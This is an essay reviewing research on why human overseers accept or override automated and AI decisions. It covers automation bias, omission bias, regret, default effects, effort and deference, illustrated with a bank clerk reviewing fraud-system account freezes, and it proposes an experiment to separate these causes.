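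The experimenters also told some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this by looking back through the data, so it cannot show that the feeling caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The result is therefore a weak basis for using accountability as a remedy.

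Automated aids can mislead experts in other fields too. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow the advice.

### Not looking and not believing

A clerk can follow a wrong directive in at least two ways when the evidence against it is on the screen. The clerk might never look at the payslips, or might see that they contradict the system and conclude that the system must be right. The remedy depends on which happened. Putting the payslips next to the recommendation would help a clerk who never looked at them, but not one who saw them and trusted the system anyway.

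Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, covers both possibilities but gives the central role to attention. The review connects automation bias with *automation complacency*, the insufficient monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. They give less attention to the raw data because the automation seems to be handling it. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

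On this account, attention can also fail when someone is looking in the right place. A person who already believes the warning may look at a normal gauge without registering that it is normal, or may explain the reading away. The pilots' false memories are consistent with this idea, but also with the possibility that they never looked at the gauge.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The crew experiment is consistent with this, since students who had learned about the errors still followed more than two of the six wrong directives. But that was a third fewer than under the ordinary instructions, so training can still be useful to a bank even if it doesn't prevent the bias.

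Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios. She asked 70 students to imagine a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. The scenario put the two sources side by side, so no student could overlook the gauges.

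The students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable and showed almost no average bias towards the computer. On a scale from -1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.01. Skitka inferred that commission errors in the flight task came from failing to look at the gauges rather than from discounting them.

That inference goes a little too far. A student who has read that the computer is right 50% of the time and the gauges 80% of the time already knows which source is more reliable. In a cockpit, nobody supplies those percentages, and the warning is flashing. The experiment shows that people *can* weigh the two sources fairly when they are told how accurate each one is, but it doesn't show what they do under pressure. The average also hid a split between one cluster of students who leaned towards the computer and another who leaned towards the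 gauges.

### A preference for doing something

Skitka herself noticed another possible explanation for the results of the flight experiments. The aid always told people to do something, while the gauges usually implied that they should do nothing or something else. So a student who followed a wrong directive may just have preferred to act, without trusting the computer.

Two more scenarios varied which source indicated that action was needed. In the car scenario, half of the 69 students read that the computer told them to stop immediately while the gauges looked normal. The other half read that the gauges showed a problem but the computer reported none. In the nuclear scenario, 61 students decided whether to shut down a reactor based on similarly conflicting evidence.

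The students tended to side with whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario they averaged +0.36 when the computer recommended the shutdown and -0.38 when the gauges did. These averages are nearly equal and opposite, so the students showed no particular preference for the computer. Their preference for shutting down the reactor was stronger when a failure to do so could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, they preferred stopping only when the driver was in a safe neighbourhood.

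This leaning toward action runs against omission bias, which is distinct from omission errors and would make people wary of causing harm by acting. But in Skitka's scenarios, stopping the car and shutting down the reactor were also the cautious choices. The students might have chosen just as readily to leave a reactor off if that had been the safe option.

For an overseer, the cautious choice is sometimes not to act. Under a veto, the clerk acts by stopping a freeze, but a clerk who wants to protect the bank from fraud will leave the freeze in place. Under approval, the clerk acts by confirming the freeze. A preference for acting would therefore push the clerk towards overriding under a veto and towards accepting under approval, while the effect of a preference for caution would depend on whose loss the clerk had in mind. Skitka's experiments can't show which preference a bank should expect.

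### Trusting silence and obeying alarms

Joachim Meyer distinguished *compliance* with an alerting system, which means responding when it raises an alarm, from *reliance* on it, which means carrying on as normal while it is silent. Too much compliance produces commission errors, and too much reliance produces omission errors.

Meyer's terms also cover the mistakes that Skitka and Mosier left out. A clerk with too little compliance dismisses true alarms, which is a wrongful override. A clerk with too little reliance keeps searching accounts that the system has rightly passed over. This takes time, and if the clerk wrongly concludes that an account is fraudulent, the result is also a wrongful override.

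How much people comply with a system's alarms and rely on its silence depends partly on the mistakes they have seen it make. False alarms reduce compliance because people learn that an alarm may mean nothing. After misses, people rely on the system less and go back to watching the raw data, since there may be a problem even when no alarm sounds. The two effects are unlikely to be fully separate, because a clerk who is sick of false alarms may also stop trusting the system when it is silent.

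The designer of an alerting system has to balance misses against false alerts. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which concerns warnings about nearby aircraft, describes this choice using signal detection theory. A system's *sensitivity* is its ability to tell real events from non-events, and its *threshold* is how much evidence it needs before it sounds. For a given sensitivity, a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alerts.

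Suppose the bank's fraud system scans 10,000 accounts a day, and thieves have got into 20 of them. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of rare events.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen accounts flagged, of 20 | 19 | 12 |
| Honest accounts flagged, of 9,980 | 200 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 38% |
| Share of unflagged accounts that are honest | 99.99% | 99.92% |

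With the low threshold, a clerk who freezes every flagged account inconveniences 200 honest customers a day. After a week, the clerk may start to dismiss flags at a glance and so miss some of the 19 real thefts. With the high threshold, more than a third of flags are right, so the clerk can more easily keep acting on them. But eight stolen accounts are among the 9,968 that the system did not flag.

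The bottom row helps to explain why omission errors are so persistent. Well over 99.9% of unflagged accounts involve no theft at either threshold, even though the high threshold misses eight times as many thefts. A clerk who checked unflagged accounts at random would have to open more than a thousand, on average, to find one theft. It is therefore sensible for the clerk to trust the absence of a flag almost always, and experience will hardly ever show the clerk where that trust is misplaced, whereas a false alarm at least leads to a complaint from the customer.

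### Clinicians who corrected the software but added less

The clearest example of the two errors behaving differently involves no alarms. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied 18 people with clinical training as they labelled hospital notes. They had to find every medical term in a note and match it to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. For example, "TNBC" should become "triple-negative breast cancer". Researchers use such labels to train language software, and automated help is attractive because the work is tedious.

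In the first stage of the experiment, participants highlighted terms themselves. Most of them then saw a list of ten suggested labels, and they could also search the vocabulary. They were good at knowing when to search. They searched only 17% of the time when the list contained a correct label, but more than 80% of the time when the software couldn't handle the term.

Levy and colleagues also removed the correct label from some lists where the software would normally have supplied it. Participants who saw these lists searched only 73% of the time and labelled 53% of the terms correctly, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some chose a label that was nearly right, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo" instead of "echocardiogram". They seem to have learned where the software was reliable and stopped checking there, which works well unless the software starts to fail in those places.

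The second stage is more relevant to omission errors. The software highlighted and labelled many of the terms in advance for most participants, who could accept, change or delete its suggestions. They accepted correct suggestions more than 99% of the time. When the software had highlighted a genuine term but labelled it wrongly, the median participant kept the wrong label in only 17% of cases. One group also saw highlights on text that needed no label, such as the word "sister", and kept a third of them. Warning flags on the software's low-confidence labels made no noticeable difference.

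Participants with suggestions, however, labelled a median of 58% of the terms that the software had left unmarked, while those without suggestions labelled 74%. Compared with their own performance on similar terms in the first stage, participants with suggestions did 12% worse on average and those without them did 4% better.

In Skitka and Mosier's terms, the participants avoided most of the possible commission errors and made more omission errors. A reader can see a wrong label on the screen and judge it, but nothing prompts the reader to check an unmarked phrase. Similarly, someone who reviews only what an AI system produces could have an excellent record of correcting its errors while missing much of what the system leaves out.

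Parts of the evidence are weak. Only four of the 18 participants had finished medical school, and the group without suggestions in the second stage had three people. The participants also knew that no patient would suffer from a missing label. Comparing participants with their own earlier work is more persuasive than comparing the groups, because only one participant with suggestions did better than before on the unmarked terms.

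Skill didn't protect people from accepting wrong labels. One participant accepted 58% of them despite above-average accuracy in the first stage, while the one who accepted the fewest, 8%, had found fewer terms than average. Participants also didn't notice how the suggestions had affected them. Everyone who had suggestions said the software's labels made it easier to deal with the remaining terms. One participant, whose score on the unmarked terms had dropped from 63% to 37%, wrote, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated."

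As in the flight task, the aid still helped overall, and participants with suggestions found slightly more of the terms. That may be enough for someone who needs a usable set of labels today. The omissions are more worrying if the labels are used to retrain the software, since the terms it missed are the ones it most needs to learn. A bank that retrained its fraud system on cases its clerks had reviewed would have the same problem, because any theft that both the system and the clerk had missed would be labeled as honest in the training data.

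## Omission bias, regret and defaults

A clerk who thinks a freeze is probably wrong might let it go ahead anyway. Automation bias, which helps to explain why a clerk might not notice the fraud system's mistake, doesn't explain this. One possible reason is *omission bias*, which means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, or choosing as if it were worse.

Suppose an AI system decides to freeze a customer's account. A clerk who can veto the freeze thinks there is a 60% chance that the customer is innocent, and that freezing an innocent customer's account does as much harm as letting a thief use a stolen one. Stopping the freeze is then the better bet. But the clerk may feel responsible if they stop the freeze and a thief empties the account, and may blame the system if the freeze goes ahead and an innocent customer can't pay the rent. A clerk who expects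 to feel this way has a motive to let the freeze go ahead, even though it is the worse bet.

### Reluctance to vaccinate

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked students about a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the flu, but its side effects kill some children. In one experiment, 28 students said how high the vaccine's death rate could be before they would refuse it for their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000, but the students' average limit was about 5.5 in 10,000.

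Another group of 53 students set the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept in a compulsory vaccination programme. Almost a quarter would accept no deaths, and only 9% would accept the highest rate, 9 in 10,000. Ritov and Baron then changed one detail, so that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. The number of lives saved was the same as before, but now 47% accepted the highest rate. Many students seem to have objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, and to have given less thought to the children who would die without the vaccine.

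Forty students read how many children the vaccine kills and wrote down how deadly the flu would have to be before they would vaccinate. Their average answer was 2,584 when the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000, and 10,693 when it killed 1,000 in 100,000. Ritov and Baron conclude that the flu had to be at least ten times as deadly as the vaccine for the students to vaccinate.

That ratio calls for some caution because the size of the bias depends heavily on how the question is put. The students who set a limit on the vaccine's risk were willing to vaccinate when the flu was less than twice as deadly as the vaccine. A few very large answers can also pull up an average. Ritov and Baron say that most of their subjects showed no bias. This is hard to reconcile with the answers about the compulsory programme, though some of those students objected to compulsion as such.

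Missing information made the students more reluctant to act, even when the information could not have helped them. In one experiment, 30 students learned that only certain children were at risk from the vaccine and that no test could identify them. The overall risk was unchanged, but 18 students became less willing to vaccinate and three became more willing. Learning that only certain children were at risk from the flu itself had no consistent effect. If overseers are similar, a clerk may worry much more about what she doesn't know when she considers blocking a freeze than when she lets one through.

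### A tennis match, a runaway train and a risky treatment

People often have good reason to judge inaction more leniently than action. Someone who fails to prevent harm may not have known about it, while someone who causes harm by acting usually acted intentionally. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, argue that omission bias is the same leniency applied where these reasons don't hold. Their experiments therefore tried to hold knowledge and intention constant.

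In their best-known scenario, John, a club tennis player, is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's house dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it himself and John keeps quiet. In both, John wants Lendl to be ill, and Lendl is. Of 57 students, 37 rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. A second scenario, about a witness who either lies to the police or says nothing, gave almost the same result.

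Most of the students who excused John's silence said he had done less to cause the illness. One wrote that John "doesn't plant the seed, he just lets it grow", which is close to Foot's idea of allowing harm.

In a follow-up that made John's intention clearer, he is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it, so he does not need to speak. Of the 33 students who agreed that John's intention was the same whether or not he spoke, ten still thought that speaking was worse, and none thought that silence was worse. The bias was much less common than before, but the follow-up also differed in other ways, such as omitting the result of the match.

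In another scenario, a runaway train was heading for some workmen, and a mechanic could switch it to a second track with other men on it. Of 32 students, 21 thought it worse to switch the train from two men to three than to leave it heading for three. Four considered not acting at least as important as saving a life.

The scenario closest to an overseer's choice is medical. A patient has an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that danger but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In another version, the two percentages are swapped. Forty-eight students rated each option from -100 to 100, imagining themselves as the doctor, the patient and a public-health official. When they imagined being the doctor, their average ratings were:

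| | Treating is safer | Doing nothing is safer |
|---|---|---|
| **Treat** | 53 | -52 |
| **Do nothing** | -38 | 63 |

Omission bias affected the students' ratings far more than it affected which option they preferred. They rated doing nothing somewhat more favourably than treating at the same level of risk, but they still preferred the safer option by a wide margin. Across the three roles, they favoured the riskier option in 13% of comparisons when it meant doing nothing, and in 2% when it meant treating.

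Spranca and colleagues also tried to find out which aspect of inaction people excuse. They described a soldier who wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one version, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it. In another, he is blocking the antenna and stays where he is. He does nothing in either version, but 14 of 27 students thought blocking the antenna was worse, and none thought the reverse. If the soldier had been absent, the message would still have been missed in the first version but received in the second. So many people consider what would have happened in someone's absence, as well as whether the person moved.

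### Replications and the size of the effect

Critics of this research doubted that omission bias is general. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, summarise the objections of the psychologists Connolly and Reb. They argued that vaccination is an unusual case because many people have fixed views about risking a child's life. They also argued that the numerical questions are confusing, and that a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating might give a different result. Finally, they suggested that the effect might depend on showing people the action and the inaction side by side.

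Jamison and colleagues tested the last objection by repeating the tennis and witness scenarios with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. Participants still rated the harmful actions as more immoral than the harmful omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis scenario and 0.47 in the witness scenario.

In this design, however, participants who read about silence also thought the harm was less intentional, particularly in the witness scenario, so some of their leniency may reflect a reasonable guess about motives. A bank manager who learns that a clerk let a bad freeze through might similarly assume that the clerk had missed the error, and would often be right.

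*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles. On average, people rated harmful actions as worse than matching inactions by 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. An effect of 0.45 means that about two-thirds of people judging the action would rate it as worse than the average rating of the inaction, while a difference of 0.14 would be hard to notice. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results.

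The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame. This matters for oversight because the studies that show omission bias most clearly ask people to judge someone else, while an overseer has to choose. The effect also varied widely between studies. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an earlier poster from the same project, estimated that about 94% of the variation reflected real differences between studies, not chance, and noted that some studies had found little effect or the opposite one. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to what a particular bank's clerks will do.

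### Regret and what counts as normal

Regret is another possible reason to avoid overriding. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) describes a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which two investors lose the same amount of money. One switched his investment from firm A to firm B, while the other considered switching but did not. People think the investor who switched will feel more regret.

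Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed an explanation called *norm theory* in 1986. When something bad happens, people compare it with what might have happened instead. They can imagine the alternative more easily when the event followed from something unusual, and this makes the regret stronger. For example, people expect a driver to feel worse about a crash if he took a new route for the scenery than if he took his usual route home. In the investment case, leaving the money alone seems normal, so the loss feels worse after a switch.

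Under norm theory, action can be as normal as inaction. Feldman and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Miller never explained why inaction should be normal, and that later research distinguished three sources of normality: a person's past behaviour, the expectations that come with the situation, and what other people do. For a clerk, all three could make overriding abnormal. The clerk may not have stopped a freeze for months, the manager may expect few overrides, and colleagues may never make any. In a fraud team that stops a third of all freezes, an override would be normal, and norm theory would predict less regret about one that went wrong.

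An earlier bad outcome can change whether action or inaction seems normal. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) reports four experiments that varied what had happened before the decision. After a good outcome, or when there was no earlier outcome, people attributed more regret to action, as in the investment case. After a bad outcome, they attributed more regret to inaction. Someone who has just seen things go wrong has a reason to change something, so carrying on as before is harder to justify.

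Suppose the fraud system wrongly locks a pensioner out of her account on Monday and the local paper reports it. On Tuesday, the clerk might regret letting a similar freeze through more than stopping one that turned out to be right. The effect is less clear if Monday's bad outcome followed an override. The clerk might feel that something has to change, but the obvious change would be to leave the system alone.

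People can also judge inaction more leniently than action but expect it to bring more regret. Jamison and colleagues asked how much John and the witness would regret what they had done, and participants expected slightly more regret after silence than after action. One explanation they offer is that someone who set out to harm a rival might regret not having tried harder. An honest clerk has more in common with the investors than with John, but the result shows that evidence that people judge inaction more leniently isn't automatically evidence about regret.

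Regret also depends on finding out what happened, and a lender discovers that a clerk was wrong to override an AI's loan refusal far more readily than that a clerk was wrong to accept one. In the investment scenario, the experimenter reveals what would have happened under the other choice. The clerk doesn't get that information from the bank, and so may accumulate painful memories of overrides and hardly any of acceptances. Even so, Ritov and Baron argue that avoiding regret is a poor justification for letting a greater harm happen, because someone other than the decision-maker suffers the harm.

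### The pull of the default

The *default effect* is the tendency to end up with whichever option takes effect if one does nothing. For example, more people agree to be organ donors if the form counts them as donors unless they object. A default can affect people's choices even when they do not fear doing harm.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. On a standard conversion, an effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about three-quarters. Results varied widely, and in two studies the default made people less likely to choose the option. The studies examined matters such as consumer and environmental choices, not people supervising an AI system, so the average is only a rough indication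 of the effect a bank might see.

Researchers have proposed at least three causes of the default effect:

- *Ease*: keeping the default takes less effort than changing it.
- *Implied endorsement*: people take the default as a hint about what the designer recommends.
- *Reference point*: people compare the other options with the default, and what they would lose by leaving it weighs more than what they would gain.

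Under a veto, all three would favour letting the freeze go ahead. Implied endorsement is the most defensible of them. If the bank lets freezes take effect without a signature, the clerk may infer that the bank has tested the system and found it reliable. If the bank demands approval before every freeze, the clerk may infer the opposite. Either inference could be correct, and the clerk would then be making reasonable use of information. The inference is a mistake if the bank chose the setting for another reason, such as saving staff time. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects where people saw them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs.

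The default is not always the existing state of affairs, though. When a clerk with a veto does nothing, an account that was open becomes frozen. A clerk who likes to leave things as they are could therefore be drawn both to doing nothing and to keeping the account open. Ritov and Baron mention other experiments of theirs in which people had to act to prevent a change. In those experiments, the difference between acting and not acting mattered, but preserving the existing state did not. Baron and Ritov also varied the two separately in *Reference points and omission bias*. People always judged actions more harshly than omissions when they led to the worse outcome, but the difference shrank or reversed for the better outcome. If that carries over to oversight, a clerk with a veto will tend to let the freeze go ahead even though it changes the customer's position.

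### Writers who left the AI's words in

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how people experience accepting suggestions from an AI writing assistant. The researchers asked 19 people to write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for a couple of seconds, the assistant suggested the next words at the cursor. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side. Afterwards, they replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking.

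One writer said that suggestions were "more like a default", and another said they would "leave it in" if they agreed with a suggestion. But the suggestion wasn't in the text yet. The software recorded accepting a suggestion and ignoring it as different responses, so accepting one apparently required an action. Strictly speaking, the AI's words were not the default, but they were already on the screen in finished form, and at least some writers felt that they were deciding whether to remove them.

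Some writers had a low threshold for accepting suggestions. One accepted them because they "didn't contradict" what the writer was going to say. Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Writers also felt free to accept suggestions because they could edit the text later. A bank clerk can't rely on correcting an account freeze later, since the customer may miss a rent payment before anyone reverses it.

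The evidence for a default effect here is weak. The word "default" comes from one participant, and Bhat and colleagues say only that the pattern potentially suggests such an effect. Writers gave other reasons for accepting, including agreement, admiration for the prose and the effort of writing their own. The stakes were also low, since the writing was about social media and no one could lose money on it.

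Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment, of which 829 involved an AI assistant. Writers who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. A suggestion could therefore still influence a writer who rejected it. Similarly, a clerk who rejects the fraud system's freeze and imposes a spending limit instead may have taken the idea of a restriction from the system.

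### Does omission bias make overseers intervene too little?

These findings suggest an argument that human overseers will let too many bad AI decisions stand:

1. An overseer experiences accepting the system's choice as doing nothing.
2. An overseer experiences overriding it as doing something.
3. People give more weight to harm they cause by acting than to equal harm they allow by not acting.
4. So an overseer will let some choices stand even when overriding them would probably do less harm.

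The argument is strongest under a veto, where a clerk accepts a freeze by doing nothing. When the clerk must approve the freeze before it happens, accepting takes a click, so the premise that acceptance feels like inaction looks false. The example of the soldier with the antenna strengthens this objection. Under a veto, the freeze would have gone ahead without the clerk, which many people treat as an excuse. A clerk who approves a freeze doesn't have this excuse, because the account would have stayed open without the click.

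But accepting with a click may still not feel like acting. The writers took some action to accept each suggestion, yet one still spoke of leaving it in. A clerk who approves two hundred freezes a day may come to feel the same way, and see the click as just a way to bring up the next file. The fraud system is also an obvious second cause of the harm, and Spranca and colleagues found that when people excused someone, they often cited another cause. So a click probably weakens the premise but doesn't always defeat it.

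Overriding isn't always an action either. Under approval, a clerk can block a freeze by leaving it in the queue. Omission bias would then lead to too much blocking. The direction of the error depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What happens if the clerk does nothing | Error that omission bias would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The freeze goes ahead | Accepting too many wrong freezes |
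| Approval before action | The account stays open | Blocking too many correct freezes |
| Clerk must choose "freeze" or "leave open" | Nothing, until the clerk chooses | Unclear, since both choices need an action |

Anyone who says that omission bias makes people defer to AI therefore needs to say which arrangement they have in mind.

There is reasonable evidence that people give more weight to harm caused by acting when they make moral judgments, but less evidence that they do so when they choose what to do. In the medical scenario, students picked the riskier inaction in only about one comparison in eight. This result can't be applied directly to a bank, but it suggests that omission bias would matter mainly in close cases, where the clerk thinks overriding is only slightly better. It is unlikely to hold back a clerk who is sure the system has made a serious mistake.

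An overseer's duty may even reverse the bias. Ritov and Baron report that people in a position of responsibility can show the opposite preference, and Yeung and colleagues found some indication that the effect depends on responsibility that comes with a role. This makes sense if a clerk's job is to stop bad freezes. However, a job title alone may not be enough, since the students in the medical scenario also favoured inaction when they imagined being a doctor or a public-health official. Doctors may feel a duty not to harm patients through treatment, so what the duty requires probably matters more than whether there is one. A clerk whose manager says "don't interfere without good reason" has a duty that reinforces omission bias.

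A recent failure by the system could also reverse the bias, if Zeelenberg and colleagues' finding about regret carries over to choices. A clerk might then intervene too little during a quiet month and too much after a scandal, even though the system's accuracy hasn't changed.

Even if all the premises hold, they imply only that a clerk will override less often than the clerk's own estimate of the harms would justify. If the clerk's doubts are usually mistaken, omission bias will prevent some wrongful overrides and leave customers better off. A low rate of overriding isn't evidence of omission bias, because clerks may also accept freezes to save effort or because they trust the system more than themselves.

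Omission bias is therefore a plausible reason why people wrongly accept AI decisions that take effect unless vetoed, though its effect is probably modest. There is little reason to treat it as a general explanation of why people go along with AI.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies changed the default while keeping an AI system's advice the same. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell reluctance to act from trust in the system, because both lead the clerk to do nothing when the system's decision stands unless the clerk vetoes it.

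A direct test could use the bank's fraud system. Participants would read the same files and see the same recommendations, some of them wrong. The system would recommend freezing some accounts and leaving others open, so that following its advice would not always mean freezing. The experimenters would randomly assign each participant to one of these arrangements:

- The system's choice takes effect after one minute unless the participant presses a key.
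- The opposite of the system's choice takes effect after one minute unless the participant presses a key.
- The participant must press one of two keys, and nothing takes effect until then.

If people accept the system's choices because they avoid acting, they should accept most often when the system's choice is the default and least often when the opposite choice is. If they accept because they trust the system, they should accept about equally often in all three arrangements. If they mostly want to leave customers' accounts alone, they should follow advice to keep an account open more readily than advice to freeze it, whatever the default.

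The experimenters would also need to rule out other causes of a default effect. To equalise effort, they could have every participant wait out the minute and press a key to reach the next file. To avoid implying that they endorse the default, they could set it by tossing a coin in front of the participant. A difference that remained after both measures would point to omission bias or to the default's role as a reference point. Those two would still be hard to separate, because people tend to use doing nothing as their reference point.

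Wrongful acceptances and wrongful overrides should carry the same real cost, such as an equal deduction from a donation to charity, and the experimenters should count them separately. If making the system's choice the default only makes people less willing to override, wrongful acceptances will rise and wrongful overrides will fall. If it also makes people less attentive, they will become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, and the experimenters could use a log of which documents they opened to help explain why.

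The gap in the medical scenario was 11 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large in close cases, the experimenters would need about 320 people in each arrangement if each person judged one file. They could also show half of the participants a serious mistake by the system beforehand. If Zeelenberg and colleagues' result extends from regret to decisions, those participants should be less inclined to do nothing and let the system's next choice take effect.

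## Effort and deference as other reasons for accepting

Apart from omission bias, a clerk might let a freeze go ahead because stopping it is more work, for example if the bank requires a phone call to the customer and a written reason for each override. Or the clerk might defer to the fraud system, believing that it recognises fraud better than any clerk does.

The explanations differ in what would change the clerk's behaviour. Suppose the bank makes one of these changes and leaves everything else as it is:

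| What the bank changes | If clerks dislike acting | If clerks avoid work | If clerks defer to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes happen by default instead of waiting for a click | Accept more | Little change | Little change |
| Each override needs a written reason | Little change | Accept more | Little change |
| The screen says that a colleague proposed the freeze | No change | No change | Accept less |

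In a real bank, a clerk can have all three motives at once, and one who must give written reasons for overriding can also infer that the manager is suspicious of overrides. But researchers have varied both how much work overriding takes and where a recommendation appears to come from, and a dislike of acting explains neither set of results.

### Making corrections more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table and a claim about one number in it. The researchers had written the claims themselves and knew which were wrong. Participants marked each claim as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type the right figure whenever they marked a claim incorrect.

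Everyone had to choose one of two answers, so neither answer counted as inaction. Participants who had to type a figure still marked fewer claims incorrect. They accepted more wrong figures, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer right ones.

This did not reduce their overall accuracy. They judged 68% of claims correctly, compared with 66% for those who didn't have to type anything, which amounts to one extra correct answer for every seven people. The difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' demographics, their attitudes to AI and the time they took. Even after adjustment, those who had to type made fewer corrections and fewer wrongful overrides. So a bank that requires a written reason for each override may get fewer overrides without worse decisions overall, though more of the remaining errors will be wrongful acceptances.

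Neither group did very well. Beck and colleagues counted only the last seven of the ten claims. Four of those seven were wrong, so someone who marked everything incorrect would have scored 57%. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. One correct figure also required specialist knowledge, and 21% of participants accepted it.

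These difficult tables suggest a second explanation for the main result. To correct a figure, participants have to know the right one as well as make the effort to type it. A participant who suspects a mistake but can't find a better number may decide that the original was right. This would reduce wrongful overrides, because when the AI's figure is right there is no better one to find. It would also increase wrongful acceptances when the participant notices an error but can't work out the correct figure. Beck and colleagues' results fit this explanation as well as they fit a reluctance to type.

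Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the AI's suggestions while another corrects the ones the first group flags. If the extra typing discourages people from reporting errors they have noticed, this division would help. But if looking for the right answer makes people reconsider bad objections, separating the tasks would bring back the wrongful overrides.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus for accuracy. If people accept wrong figures to save effort, the bonus should help, but it made no meaningful difference. This was a weak test, though, because the bonus was only £0.75 on top of a £1.95 fee and went to the most accurate tenth of participants, so it was worth about 7.5 pence per person on average. The researchers also suggest that people were already trying their best and that the task was too hard for extra effort to help.

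### Early errors and attitudes to AI

The same experiment gives mixed evidence about deference. The AI's first three claims were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The accuracy of these early claims had no meaningful effect on how participants judged the other seven, even though someone who accepts an AI's figures because it seems competent should become more suspicious after three mistakes in a row.

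One possible reason is that early mistakes could only put off participants who noticed them. Beck and colleagues suggest two others. People may have had firm beliefs about AI that three examples could not change, or they may have judged each claim separately.

Participants' attitudes to AI and automation predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions on the subject in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who liked AI accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics corrected more of them and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more figures that were right.

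Beck and colleagues' results don't show that a bank should hire sceptics, because more than half of the claims that counted were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject them. In an invented example, a sceptical clerk catches 80% of a system's mistakes but rejects 30% of its correct choices, while a trusting clerk catches 70% and rejects 20%. With the study's mix of claims, the sceptic would be right 76% of the time and the trusting clerk 74%. If the system made mistakes in only 5% of cases, the sceptic would be right about 71% of the time and the trusting clerk about 80%.

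The deference explanation predicts the link between attitudes and acceptance. However, researchers cannot randomly assign people to like AI, and people who like it may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect how they check figures. To isolate deference, researchers need to change only what people believe about the source of a recommendation.

### The same harsh grade from an AI or a colleague

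*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. It was too harsh for some teachers' student, who had four right answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for others', who had one right answer and deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

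Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off, whether the 5 was too high or too low.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | -0.11 (-0.63 to 0.41) |

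When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had assigned the grade. A general reluctance to act can't explain this, because teachers had to enter a different number to correct the grade whichever label they saw. Entering an 8 is also no more work than entering a 5, so effort can't explain it either, and something about the AI label itself must have made the difference.

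The size of the effect is less certain. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22%, but this figure comes from the adjusted difference. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The measure also doesn't show whether fewer teachers corrected the AI's grade or they made smaller corrections.

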